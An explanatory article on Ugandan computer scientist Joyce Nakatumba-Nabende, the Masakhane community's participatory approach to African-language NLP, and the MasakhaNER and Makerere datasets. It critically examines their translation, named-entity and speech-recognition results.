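# Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, Masakhane and participatory research on African languages

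## What is Masakhane, and why does it say speakers should build technology for their own languages?

Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende is a Ugandan computer scientist. She is a senior lecturer at Makerere University in Kampala, where she heads the Artificial Intelligence Lab, and she holds one of the 40 seats on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. Makerere lists her degrees, all in computer science, as a bachelor's from Mbarara University of Science and Technology, a master's from Makerere and a doctorate from Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Neither she nor her lab started with language research. Her doctorate was about business processes. The lab grew out of a group of doctoral students around 2009 and 2010, and her colleague Mutembesa told the podcast series Practical AI's *AI in Africa* in October 2021 that it first worked mostly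 on food crops. Its language work began with speech recognition for Luganda, the main language of Uganda.

Masakhane is a pan-African community that builds language technology, largely through volunteer work. Its members hold that the people who speak a language should do the research on it, from choosing the problem to judging the result, rather than just supply data to researchers elsewhere. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende co-authored two of its datasets, MasakhaNER and MasakhaNER 2.0.

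### What the field measures

Natural language processing (NLP) is computing that handles human language, as in translation, speech recognition and text analysis. Most current systems learn from examples. A translation model, for instance, needs a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. A low-resourced language has little digital text, speech or labelled data, even if many people speak it. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), the paper that sets out Masakhane's case, reports that in May 2020 Igbo had about 27 million speakers and 1,487 Wikipedia articles, while Luo had 4.2 million speakers and no articles.

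Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed dataset with a fixed way of scoring. For translation the usual score is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases the machine's output shares with a reference translation. BLEU is quick and easy to compute, but a correct translation can score badly if its wording differs from the reference.

Named entity recognition, or NER, is the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations, and dates, in a text. In "Amina flew to Kampala on Tuesday" a good system marks a person, a place and a date. The score here is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the system's finds that are right) with recall R (the share of the true items that it finds):

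F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a text has 16 names and a system marks ten, eight of them correctly, its precision is 80%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 is about 62 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A system cannot get a high F1 by marking everything or only the easy cases.

### From a notebook to a foundation

Masakhane began in Nairobi in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African summer school in machine learning. Kathleen Siminyu, a Kenyan researcher and Masakhane organiser, told Practical AI in February 2022 that Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus founded the community. The UN also credits Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria, as a co-founder.

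Abbott and Martinus, who had trained translation models for several South African languages, came to Nairobi with a notebook, a document of ready-to-run program code. Anyone could enter a language's short code and have a first benchmark an hour or two later. In *Masakhane*, Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) explain why this worked for people without money or a laboratory. The notebook ran on a graphics processor that Google lends out free for a few hours at a time, and it came with data from JW300, a collection that pairs English with 101 African languages. Its sentences come from texts that Jehovah's Witnesses had translated for their missionary work. By 14 February 2020, the community had 144 participants from 17 African countries, the United States and Germany. Of these, 25 had published 30 translation results for 28 African languages.

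Masakhane's founders were reacting to the near absence of African institutions from major NLP conferences. Orife and colleagues put the number of living African languages at 2,144, about 30% of the world's total, and cite a count by Andrew Caines in which only five of 2,695 author affiliations at these conferences, under 0.2%, were African. They date that count to 2019, while Nekoto and colleagues date it to 2018. The earlier year is more likely, because Caines published the count in October 2019, before that year's conferences were over.

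Masakhane translates its name from isiZulu as roughly "We build together". Members need no qualifications to join but must follow a code of conduct. They work together on the chat platform Slack, on the code-sharing site GitHub and in weekly video meetings. On its website, Masakhane tells outside laboratories that members are "not just annotators or translators", and that the community does not support "Parachute Research", in which outsiders arrive with a project of no clear value to Africans. Its early papers reflect the same attitude by listing as first author the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic and stands for the whole community. Orife and colleagues also put the remaining names on their paper in random order to protest the status that academics attach to author order.

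Siminyu called Masakhane a storm that nobody coordinates. Anyone can chair the weekly meeting from a template, and projects start because a member wants them. By early 2022 its Slack group had 1,304 people, and the organisers had just registered it as the Masakhane Research Foundation so that it could receive money directly. Siminyu worried that someone would now have to decide what to fund, and that this might stifle the loose leadership she valued. Masakhane has since received funding. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes a Masakhane African Languages Hub that is collecting data in 50 languages, with a target of 500 hours of speech for each. It also describes LINGUA Africa, a joint project with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. By the time of *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), the community had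 publicly released 359 models and 25 datasets.

### The argument of the 2020 paper

Nekoto and colleagues start from the claim that the shortage of data has social causes. Colonial governments imprisoned authors for writing novels in their own languages, so fewer such novels exist. Few people from poorer societies reach doctoral study, so few researchers speak those societies' languages. Cleverer modelling, they argue, does not address these causes.

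They then name six roles that people need to fill for translation research to keep going. Stakeholders, the people the system affects, create the demand. Content creators write or record things in the language, and translators turn that content into another language. Curators choose what goes into a dataset and check it. Language technologists train the models, and evaluators measure how good the output is and report back.

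For English and French, every role has people, tools and money. Content makes translation systems possible, the systems lead to more translated text, and that text improves the next systems. For a language like Fon or Luo, this process stalls at several points. Writers may have no keyboard with the right characters. Because there is little to read online, few people look for content in the language, and so few people write any. Curators who can't read the language can't tell whether two sentences are translations of each other, so bad pairs get into the training data. Evaluators who don't speak it rely on automatic scores like BLEU. Nekoto and colleagues make this criticism even of a careful 2019 project on Nepali, Sinhala, Khmer and Pashto, in which, they say, nobody who curated the data or evaluated the output understood the languages.

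To fix this, Nekoto and colleagues propose filling the roles with people who come from the countries where the language is spoken, or who can speak it. Where that is impossible, they want the outsiders to at least be in regular contact with such people. This is participatory research, in which people without formal research training take part in the research. The lowest level of participation is crowd-sourcing, where participants only collect data. At the highest level, which researchers call "extreme citizen science", participants also help to define the problem, analyse the data and interpret the results. Nekoto and colleagues want this highest level. They say earlier crowd-sourcing projects ran into trouble because the people who made the data had no contact with the people who built the models.

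The argument is weakest where it moves from "these roles need speakers" to "speakers should take part in everything." A laboratory in California could hire an Igbo-speaking curator and an Igbo-speaking evaluator and fix two of the listed failures without giving either of them a say in the research question. The paper's answer is partly that, in practice, roles overlap. Someone who joins to translate school material may, with mentoring, learn to train models and then know what data to ask for. That is plausible, and the case study was meant to demonstrate it.

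### The case study

Nekoto and colleagues use Masakhane as their case study and report that it grew to over 400 participants from at least 20 countries within about a year. It had no entry requirements, and members voted on meeting agendas. Researchers from outside Africa could join, and many became mentors. Some participants created new data. A Nigerian team translated its own writing, including personal religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Yorùbá and Igbo, and a Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to record phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. A translator in South Africa's parliament, once in touch with a technologist, provided a way to access parliamentary texts that were public in principle but hard to obtain.

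The published paper reports 45 translation benchmarks, most of them from English into an African language. Nekoto and colleagues raised the number to 46 in a later version. Scores vary widely between languages. The best score for Tshivenda is 49.57 BLEU, while neither isiZulu model scores above 5. Scores also depend heavily on the training data. A Swahili model trained on JW300 scored 48.94 on JW300 test sentences, and one trained on a different corpus scored 3.60.

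Those numbers all come from software comparing strings of words. To find out what speakers thought of the translations, 11 volunteers evaluated 707 of them in ten days, often asking family or friends which wording was right. They worked by post-editing, which means correcting the machine's sentence until it is acceptable and then scoring the machine's version against the corrected one. The source texts were a COVID-19 questionnaire of 39 questions and statements, and excerpts from TED talks, both very different from the religious text on which nearly all the models had trained.

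| Translation from English into | Training examples | Automatic BLEU (JW300) | BLEU against corrected text (COVID-19) | BLEU against corrected text (TED) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.29 | 3.03 | 9.76 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.07 | 15.43 | – |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.33 | – | 7.90 |
| Hausa (two evaluators for COVID-19) | 333,845 | 41.11 | 26.96 and 26.56 | 20.42 |
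| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 33.74 |
| Yorùbá | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 49.22 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.84 | 31.31 | – |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.94 | – | 60.47 |

Igbo and Yorùbá are useful to compare because their models had almost the same amount of training data and similar automatic scores, 34.85 and 38.62. On the COVID-19 questionnaire, Igbo's score fell to 11.94 while Yorùbá's rose to 85.92. The Igbo output needed about 85 edits per hundred words, and the Yorùbá output needed about nine. Nekoto and colleagues attribute the difference to dialect. Igbo varies a good deal from place to place, the training data mixed its varieties, and the evaluator had to choose one.

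That may be right, but the comparison is rougher than it looks. The automatic and corrected scores use different texts and different kinds of reference. A corrected version starts from the machine's own sentence, which tends to raise the score, and a lenient corrector raises it further. Each COVID-19 figure for Igbo and Yorùbá rests on 39 sentences. With 11 volunteers spread over nine languages, most scores probably reflect one person's judgement, and the two Hausa evaluators agreed only modestly sentence by sentence (a rank correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect). Igbo also did fine on the TED talks, at 33.74, which dialect alone would not easily explain. The paper says that the JW300 score overestimates quality for every language but Yorùbá, but this does not fit its own Swahili result, where the corrected score is the higher of the two.

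The Dendi result is more convincing. Its automatic score of 22.30 suggests a poor but working system, yet a speaker who corrected the output had to replace practically everything.

### How far the evidence goes

Nekoto and colleagues present their case study as an experiment, with the hypothesis that participatory research can help translation for low-resourced languages. They judged it by the number and diversity of participants and languages, the variety of outputs, and the health of the community. No conventional team worked on the same languages with the same budget for comparison, and they acknowledge that no earlier systems existed against which to compare all their models. The study therefore shows that participatory research is possible across many languages at very low cost. Earlier in the paper, they also supposed that participation would let researchers improve the process "faster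 and more effectively", but the case study provides no evidence about this.

Over 400 people had joined Masakhane, but 32 contributed the benchmarks and 11 did the evaluation. As a sign of the community's good health, Masakhane cites a survey in which 32 of the 37 people who volunteered to answer (86.5%) said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, a 2021 survey of the field, notes that research on Swahili and Hausa grew steeply after 2018, around the time Masakhane started. But JW300 also came out in 2019, so the timing does not show how much of the growth was due to the community and how much to the data.

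Masakhane argues that speakers catch errors outsiders miss, that they set better priorities, and that they have a right to own the work. People who accept one of these claims often assume the others, though the evidence for each is quite different.

The claim about errors has the best support. Only people who could read the output could have discovered the Dendi and Igbo results. Speakers also noticed problems that scores don't measure, such as the lack of an agreed Igbo word for "data". Siminyu recalled that models trained on JW300 kept replacing ordinary words with biblical ones, which members called "biblification". But none of this requires full participation, since paid evaluators who spoke the languages would presumably have caught the same mistakes.

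Speakers chose different priorities from the industry's. Each contributor picked the language pairs he or she cared about, and an existing classification puts 16 of the target languages in its "left-behind" category, for languages with almost no data. One of the languages, Dendi, has about 257,000 speakers, and a company would probably not put it near the top of a list. Finding out whether these were better choices would require asking the people who might use the systems, and the contributors were not a cross-section of them. Most of the 37 survey respondents were undergraduates. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) praises Masakhane highly but calls it technologist-driven and suggests more discussion with communities about goals, though it grants that these technologists use what they build. Contributors were also limited to languages that had data, which in most cases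 meant languages into which Jehovah's Witnesses had already translated material.

Masakhane holds that Africans should decide what data represents them, "retain ultimate ownership of that data" and know how others use it. This is a moral principle, so translation scores can't settle whether it is right, but evidence can help show whether Masakhane follows it. The community's own history is uncomfortable here, because its first benchmarks used JW300, a collection of text whose owner, the Jehovah's Witnesses organisation, had not agreed to the use. After a year or two the organisation had JW300 taken off the internet, on the ground that researchers had copied the text from its website without permission. Siminyu said in 2022 that Masakhane had been asking for months to have it reopened.

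Masakhane is also committed to open publication, which is in tension with speakers owning their data. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that companies with far more computing power can profit from open datasets without helping the speakers. Siminyu, aware of this risk, urged language communities to consider licences that allow only academic use, or that give speakers the right to control whatever anyone builds from their data. Either kind of licence would protect ownership but make the data less open.

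Nakatumba-Nabende is not named as an author on the 2020 paper or on the shorter one by Orife and colleagues. The symbol ∀ at the head of both author lists would cover her if she was already a member, but it doesn't show what any member did. It is unclear when she joined. On Practical AI in October 2021, she referred to Masakhane as "they", and as an organisation the series would get to later. The following February, as guest co-host of the episode with Siminyu, she said she "never knew about" Masakhane's background and roots. She did know its Slack group, where researchers from her lab asked for help when a model would not run and got answers faster than by writing to the model's developer. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists Makerere's lab as an active research group, separately from Masakhane. All this suggests that she was a collaborator from an established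 laboratory rather than one of the early organisers. Masakhane has no entry requirements, so she may never have formally joined, and the firmest evidence of her part in its work is her name on the MasakhaNER papers.

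## What did the MasakhaNER papers build and find, and what was her part?

Nakatumba-Nabende is the 15th of 61 authors on *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) and the 35th of 45 on its successor, *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022). Both papers list her as a member of Masakhane. The first has seven authors from Makerere University, and she is the only one of them with the Masakhane mark beside her name. Neither paper explains what each author contributed.

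The 2022 project is better documented. Masakhane's *Lacuna Funded Project*, a page in its code repository, lists the people who ran the annotation, quality control and software, and a coordinator for each language. Peter Nabende of Makerere was the principal investigator, and Jonathan Mukiibi, also of Makerere, was the Luganda coordinator. Nakatumba-Nabende has no role on that page and is not on the team in Masakhane's grant proposal. Peter Nabende is a different person, but their similar surnames make it easy to credit her with his role.

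As head of Makerere's AI lab, she may well have recruited or supervised the people who worked on Luganda, though this is a guess. Only three people labelled the Luganda text in 2021, so at least four of the seven Makerere authors probably contributed in some other way, and she could be one of them. The whole team produced the results that follow.

### Labelling the news in ten languages

Before 2021, software generated most of the NER data for African languages. The largest collection, WikiAnn, covers 282 languages by transferring labels from English through links between Wikipedia's language editions. It has fewer than 10,000 words for most of the African languages it covers.

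For MasakhaNER, Masakhane's members gathered news in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili, Wolof and Yorùbá, using local outlets where they could. The Luganda text came from the newspaper Bukedde and the Luo text from the radio station Ramogi FM. Thirty-eight native speakers, who volunteered through the community, labelled the people, places, organisations and dates by hand. The team used dates in place of the "miscellaneous" label from CoNLL-2003, an older English benchmark, because that label was vague enough to make non-experts disagree. The dataset has about 26,700 sentences, of which 2,604 are in Luganda and only 921 in Luo.

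Adelani and colleagues translate a sentence from the BBC's Pidgin service into all the other languages to show why these languages are hard for systems trained on English. In English it reads "The Emir of Kano turbaned Zhang who has spent 18 years in Nigeria". An annotator marks Kano and Nigeria as places, Zhang as a person and "18 years" as a date. "Nigeria" has five spellings across the ten African languages, and Kano has accents in Wolof and Yorùbá. The Igbo version has 18 written out in words, which makes the date longer. Amharic has its own script with no capital letters, so a system can't use capitals to spot names, and some Amharic names are also ordinary words (*abebe* can be a person's name or a verb).

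In the Luganda sentence "Emir w'e Kano yatikkidde Zhang amaze emyaka 18 mu Nigeria", all three names are spelled as in English. But a system also uses the surrounding words to decide what kind of name each one is, and almost all of those differ from English.

After labelling, the annotators for each language met in workshops to talk through their disagreements and correct mistakes. The team then measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. The correction matters because most words in a news story are not part of a name. Two people who each marked 15% of the words at random would still agree about 75% of the time on whether a word belonged to a name. If Pₒ is the share of cases on which annotators agree and Pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, then

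κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Luganda scored 0.99 on whole names, and Kinyarwanda, Luo, Swahili and Wolof scored 1.

These scores are less impressive than they look because the team calculated them after the annotators had reconciled their labels. In the four languages with perfect scores, two people labelled each word and were told to settle any conflict between themselves. In the 2022 project, Nigerian Pidgin's kappa rose from 0.648 to 0.966 after the coordinator discussed the disagreements with the annotators. Discussion does catch slips, so the final labels are probably better for it. But a high kappa calculated after discussion is evidence that the published labels are consistent, and little evidence of whether speakers working alone would have chosen the same ones.

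### What the 2021 models could do

The team tested several models, including XLM-R, which its developers had trained on raw text in 100 languages, among them Amharic, Hausa and Swahili but not Luganda. After the team trained it further on the labelled Luganda sentences, it scored 79.7 F1 on Luganda sentences held back for testing.

They then gave XLM-R extra training on unlabelled Luganda text before training it on the same labelled sentences. This raised the score by five points to 84.7 without extra annotation, above the 81.6 of an unadapted version of XLM-R twice its size. In Wolof, fewer than 50,000 sentences of raw text raised the score from 63.9 to 68.3, but Luo gained only 0.4. Masakhane still depended on JW300, the Jehovah's Witness collection behind its first translation models, for much of the raw text. Newer models have since overtaken these 2021 results.

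According to Masakhane's notes on the dataset, a name counts as correct only if the system marks exactly the right words, so systems do badly on long names. On Luganda, XLM-R without the extra step scored 80.7 on all names, 63.8 on names of four or more words, and 73.5 on names absent from its training data. The score on absent names matters more in practice because news is full of new names. About 61% of the names in the Luganda test were absent from the training sentences.

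Most African languages have no labelled data, so the team also tried zero-shot transfer, which means training a model on labelled data in one language and testing it on another without using any labelled data from the second. They left dates out of this test and averaged the scores over Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Wolof and Yorùbá. A model trained on English averaged 37.2 F1, and one trained on Hausa averaged 53.1, even though the English data had over 14,000 training sentences and the Hausa data had 1,903. On Luganda, the English model scored 39.5 and the Hausa model 59.8, compared with 80.5 for a model trained on Luganda itself.

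Adelani and colleagues conclude that transfer works better between geographically close languages, but their results fit this poorly. Hausa, a West African language, was a slightly better source than Swahili for Luganda and Kinyarwanda, both East African. Swahili was the better source for Yorùbá, even though Yorùbá and Hausa are both spoken mostly in Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin transferred no better than English. Hausa and Swahili might have transferred well for other reasons, since both datasets came from Voice of America and XLM-R's original training included both languages.

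### Twenty languages

The 2022 dataset covers 20 languages. It drops Amharic and adds 11 others, including isiXhosa, isiZulu, chiShona and Setswana, because the first dataset had no languages from Southern Africa. It also has many more sentences per language, including 7,060 in Luganda. In its proposal, Masakhane gave both a technical reason for the work and a moral one, that software marks people as outsiders when it treats their names as errors.

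The work was more structured this time. Each language had a coordinator, who attended two online workshops and labelled 100 English sentences, which the organisers checked. The coordinator then trained and supervised three native speakers as annotators. Once the annotators had finished, a program searched for labels that looked wrong. It would flag the word "Province", for example, if it was unmarked in one sentence but usually part of a name elsewhere. Reviewing these flags was voluntary, and only ten of the 20 language teams fixed them all. The Luganda team did, but the Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda and Luo teams did not, so label quality probably varies by language in a way that the kappa scores don't reflect.

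A bigger concern is that some of the text was translated. For 11 languages, the team could not find enough original news, so it used translations of English and French articles. Luganda was one of these languages, even though Bukedde had supplied the text in 2021. A translated article can follow the phrasing of the original and differ from what a Luganda journalist would write. Adelani and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they noticed no serious problems during annotation, but they base this on impression rather than measurement.

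In one relevant experiment, they trained one model on the 2021 data and another on the 2022 data for the nine languages in both sets, and tested each on both. On the 2021 Luganda test, which is real newspaper text, the model trained on the 2021 data scored 86.0 and the other scored 79.0, even though the 2022 data has more than twice as many Luganda training sentences. Translation can't be the whole reason, because Hausa fell by 11 points in the same comparison, and its text was untranslated both times but came from different outlets. Kinyarwanda, with text from the same news site in both years, lost only 1.4 points. A change of source seems to cause much of the drop, whether or not the new text is a translation. These models will probably score lower on text other than news, which the 2022 paper also warns about.

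When trained on data from the same set, the best model in the 2022 paper averaged 87.0 F1 over the 20 languages and scored 89.6 on Luganda. It was a version of XLM-R with extra training on 17 African languages. The ordinary XLM-R of the same size averaged 85.1. The paper's comparison of mBERT and AfriBERTa is unreliable because their scores are identical for 16 of the 20 languages, which is almost certainly a copying error.

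### Which language to learn from

The main finding of the 2022 paper is that the choice of source language affects zero-shot transfer. Adelani and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 42 languages and tested it on their 20. The average F1 score was 56.9 with English as the source and 71.3 with the best source for each target language. As before, these tests exclude dates.

| Tested on | Best single source | F1 from best source | F1 from English | F1 from its own data |
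|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | isiZulu | 83.7 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| isiZulu | isiXhosa | 82.1 | 44.7 | 88.6 |
| chiShona | isiZulu | 77.5 | 37.1 | 96.0 |
| Luganda | Kinyarwanda | 81.1 | 76.5 | 91.5 |
| Yorùbá | Hausa | 50.3 | 40.4 | 88.3 |
| Swahili | German | 88.7 | 87.9 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 20 | | 71.3 | 56.9 | 87.3 |

The most dramatic result is for isiXhosa, where a model trained on English finds almost nothing and one trained on isiZulu does nearly as well as one trained on isiXhosa itself. Capital letters probably explain much of this. Both languages attach a prefix to a name and capitalise the letter after it, so in isiZulu a man called Sipho is *uSipho*, and *oSipho* means Sipho and the people with him. English names start with a capital, and a model that relies on this makes mistakes in isiXhosa. The isiXhosa and isiZulu texts also both came from the newspaper Isolezwe, which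 may have helped by giving them many names in common. It can't have helped very much, though, because a model trained on chiShona text from Voice of America still scored 74.0 on isiXhosa.

The choice of source language matters far less for Luganda. Kinyarwanda, a related language from a neighbouring country, gives 81.1, and English gives 76.5. Luganda is more typical than isiXhosa. The three languages that put capitals in the middle of a word (isiXhosa, isiZulu and chiShona) account for nearly half of the total gain over English. Without them, the average advantage of the best source over English falls from about 14 points to about nine.

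Even nine points is optimistic for someone starting on a new language, because the team identified the best source from the test scores, and someone without labelled test data would have to guess. The team tried LangRank, a program that predicts a good source from features such as geographical distance, grammar and the number of words that two datasets share. Its top-ranked sources averaged 64.2, about seven points better than English. For Luganda it ranked Luo first, which scored 75.9, slightly worse than English.

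It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the languages themselves rather than the datasets. Each language has only one dataset, and "English" here means CoNLL-2003, a benchmark almost 20 years old at the time. A model trained on recent English-language news from Kampala or Lagos might have done much better, since its training data would have named many of the same politicians and towns. The paper's analysis supports this, because geographical distance and shared words were the two most useful features for predicting a good source language. African sources were also not always best, since Swahili and Setswana both did best with German. The case against using English by default is still strong, but the case for any particular replacement is weaker and would need testing for most languages.

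Labelling a few hundred sentences may be a better use of time than a long search for the right source language. Adelani and colleagues report that labelling 100 sentences takes about 30 minutes, and 500 about two and a half hours. A model trained on 100 sentences of the target language scores below 50 F1, and one trained on 500 scores above 75, so two more hours of labelling adds at least 25 points. Zero-shot transfer from the best source language comes close to the result of 500 labelled sentences in most languages, and combining the two does better than either. For a group of speakers who can spare an afternoon, this is probably the most useful result in either paper, although the times exclude training the annotators and settling their disagreements.

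### From volunteers to paid annotators

The 2021 annotators were unpaid but became authors of the paper. In 2022, annotators earned $10 an hour and labeled about 200 sentences an hour, so one person could label all the Luganda sentences in about 35 hours for around $350. The money came from a grant by the Lacuna Fund, which was set up by the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre. The fund lists Nakatumba-Nabende as a member of its language technical advisory panel.

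Pay made the work possible for people who couldn't afford to volunteer, but it also seems to have changed who got credit. The project had about 60 annotators, three for each of 20 languages. The 2022 paper has 45 authors, 19 of whom appear on the project page as language coordinators, so most of the annotators cannot be among the authors. Its ethics statement describes native speakers as involved throughout the project, in line with Masakhane's participatory principles. That fits the coordinators well. For an annotator who was paid by the hour and whose name is not on the paper, the arrangement looks closer to ordinary contract work, although the employer was a project led from an African university and the supervisor spoke the same language.

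Masakhane released the 2021 dataset for non-commercial use only, but its proposal for the 2022 labels promised a licence that lets anyone, including companies, reuse the data if they give credit. In the proposal, Masakhane raised the fear that others would misuse African data, and planned to publish an ethics manifesto and a description of appropriate uses with the dataset. Neither document would bind companies as the earlier licence did.

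## How did she use the participatory approach in her own projects?

Nakatumba-Nabende's own role is clearest in a project on Swahili and four Ugandan languages: Luganda, Runyankore-Rukiga, Acholi and Lumasaba. She is the first of 11 authors, all from Makerere, on the project's main paper, *Building Text and Speech Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Nakatumba-Nabende, Babirye and colleagues, 2024). They say they followed a participatory approach, citing Nekoto and colleagues, and argue that native speakers should help develop both datasets and models.

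### Gathering the text

The team began with English sentences from Wikipedia, social media, local newspapers, storybooks, novels and human rights charters. Contributors used each one as a prompt for a new English sentence on the same subject instead of translating it directly, partly to avoid copyright problems and partly because the originals were too formal. The team wanted text that people could read aloud, so each new sentence had to have 4 to 14 simple, easily pronounced words and no numbers or abbreviations. For example, "Ebola outbreaks are common in DRC" became "There is an outbreak of Ebola virus disease in Uganda".

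Translators, including linguists from Makerere's Department of African Languages, then put the new sentences into the five languages. A linguist checked each translation, and a lead for each language gave final approval.

The team also collected text in the languages from storybooks, novels, teachers' guides, radio transcripts and Bible translations, and asked native speakers to write new sentences. Some of these speakers had little access to computers, so they wrote on paper and the team typed up their sentences. Linguists could also write Luganda sentences on a website, under topics such as farming, sport and politics. The Buganda Kingdom, the traditional kingdom where Luganda is the main language, supported this work through its agencies.

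| Language | Speakers | Sentences translated from English | Sentences collected in the language | Hours recorded | Hours approved by listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luganda | 7 million | 40,000 | 400,000 | 582 | 438 |
| Swahili | 98 million | 40,000 | 200,000 | 1,100 | 393 |
| Runyankore-Rukiga | 3.4 million | 40,000 | 40,211 | – | – |
| Lumasaba | 1.6 million | 40,000 | 40,184 | – | – |
| Acholi | 1.5 million | 40,000 | 40,047 | – | – |

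The three smaller languages have almost exactly as many collected sentences as translated ones. Either the team was working to a target of 40,000, or the two sets overlap a good deal.

### Gathering the voices

The recordings come from Common Voice, a website run by Mozilla where anyone can read sentences aloud or check other people's recordings. Luganda was added in September 2020. At first, university students and members of the Association of Luganda Language Teachers met in person to record. When COVID-19 restrictions stopped the meetings, they worked from home, and the team gave them weekly internet bundles. Each month the team also gave cash to the top three readers, the top three checkers and the top three recruiters. University students in Kenya and Tanzania did the same work for Swahili.

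This brought in many young speakers. The team therefore went to the counties of Buganda to find people over 40 and speakers of other dialects, and county chiefs led the recruitment. This seems to have helped raise the share of older speakers. People over 40 account for about 9% of an earlier version of the Luganda data, which Mukiibi, Katumba and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Makerere Radio Speech Corpus*, and about 14% of the version in the 2024 paper, though roughly a quarter of the data in each version has no age recorded.

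Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues don't report the size of the cash rewards, the translators' pay rates or the total budget. This makes the project hard to copy or to compare with MasakhaNER 2.0, which published an hourly rate.

### Who made the decisions

Four of Masakhane's six roles appear in the project under nearly the same names. Native speakers created content, translators translated it, curators selected it, and the lab's researchers built the models. The paper also mentions stakeholders in evaluation, but it reports only automatic scores and no speakers' judgments of the translations. *Building a Luganda Text-to-Speech Model From Crowdsourced Data* (Kagumire, Katumba and Nakatumba-Nabende, 2024) describes a related project in which speakers did judge the output. The project used Common Voice recordings to build a program that reads Luganda aloud, and nine native speakers gave it an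 average rating of 3.55, compared with a reported 2.5 for an earlier model.

Speakers in the 2024 project chose the wording of translations, settled which sense of an English word to use, and decided whether a recording was acceptable. The chiefs had a say in who took part. But the lab chose the English sources, the rules for sentences, the rewards and the models. Much of the plan was also fixed before most contributors joined. *Machine Intelligence in Africa*, a 2024 survey, summarises what appears to be this project's proposal, which already named the five languages and possible uses such as driving aids for disabled people and tutoring software for young children.

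This differs considerably from Masakhane's translation work, where contributors picked their own languages and trained their own models. Most people in the Makerere project did something closer to crowd-sourcing, which Nekoto and colleagues put at the lowest level of participation. The project does much better on their other test, which is whether people from the countries concerned fill the roles, since a Ugandan lab ran it and Ugandan linguists checked the text. But a student who reads sentences for an internet bundle doesn't get to set the research question, as the professor who designs the project does, even though both may speak Luganda.

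The paper's most useful lessons come from things contributors did that the team hadn't planned for. Some people copied existing text and submitted it as their own, apparently to earn more. The team responded by combining payment with public recognition, which it says attracted more genuine contributors. Readers skipped some sentences much more often than others, which left those sentences with few recordings. Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues attribute some of this to sentences that were grammatical but hard to understand, which nobody noticed until people tried to read them aloud. Listeners sometimes misjudged good recordings because they weren't used to the speaker's accent. This is a problem for a project that wanted to include more accents, and having more native speakers check the data does not solve it by itself.

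Licensing was also a problem, because Common Voice accepts only text that its owners have released into the public domain without conditions. Writers of storybooks and other Luganda material were often willing to share their work but wanted credit. The team built its own recording app, Yogera, partly so that it could use text under other licences. The team also struggled to explain to contributors what they would gain from an open dataset, which brings them little recognition and no control over its use. The paper recommends having different groups of contributors help write the explanation. It might have been better to ask contributors at the start what they wanted from the project.

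The money came from the Lacuna Fund, Mozilla and GIZ, the German development agency. Nakatumba-Nabende sits on the Lacuna Fund's language advisory panel, whose members identify gaps in data, refine calls for proposals and select the proposals to fund. The fund sets up a separate panel for each call, so she may have had no say in any call her own team applied to. The fund's description of the panel doesn't include the dates of her term or any conflict-of-interest rules. She and her co-authors declare no potential conflict of interest in the 2024 paper.

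### What the first scores are worth

The 2024 paper reports translation scores of 26.0 BLEU from English into Luganda and 24.6 from Luganda into English. It gives none for the other four languages. An earlier workshop paper from the project, *Building Text and Speech Datasets for Low Resourced Languages* (Babirye, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2022), reported 37 and 36.8 BLEU.

The lower scores probably don't measure the new dataset. The 2024 paper has 40,000 English–Luganda pairs but reports using 85,120 to train and test the model. The same split and scores, to the decimal, appear in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Luganda-English Machine Translation* (Wairagala, Mukiibi and colleagues, 2022). The data for that study included 15,000 of Makerere's own pairs, 21,000 news sentences and 31,000 Bible verses. About three-quarters of the English words came from the Bible. Masakhane's members had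 complained of "biblification" in their first models, and this model seems likely to have had the same problem.

For speech recognition the usual measure is word error rate, or WER. If S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words actually spoken, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A system that gets one word wrong and misses another in a ten-word sentence has a WER of 20%. Lower is better, and a system that adds many extra words can score above 100%.

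The team trained two Luganda recognisers on Common Voice recordings. One had an error rate of 23%, and the other, which started from a model called XLS-R, had an error rate of 12%. Both used a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to follow one another. The team built it from 240,000 sentences of its own Luganda text, but Common Voice volunteers had also read sentences from that collection aloud. Unless the team removed the test sentences first, the language model's training text included some of them, and the true error rates would be higher.

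A similar problem may affect the paper's best-looking result, an F1 of 98.3 for sorting Luganda sentences by topic. The team duplicated sentences on rarer topics to balance the data. The order of its description suggests that it did this before splitting the data, which would have put copies of the same sentence in both the training and test sets.

### What English prompts leave out

Sentences translated from English tend to keep English subject matter and phrasing, so they rarely include Luganda proverbs or polite forms of address that English lacks. The project's rules also excluded long sentences and allowed almost no mixing of languages in the collected text, although, according to the paper, many East Africans mix languages when they speak.

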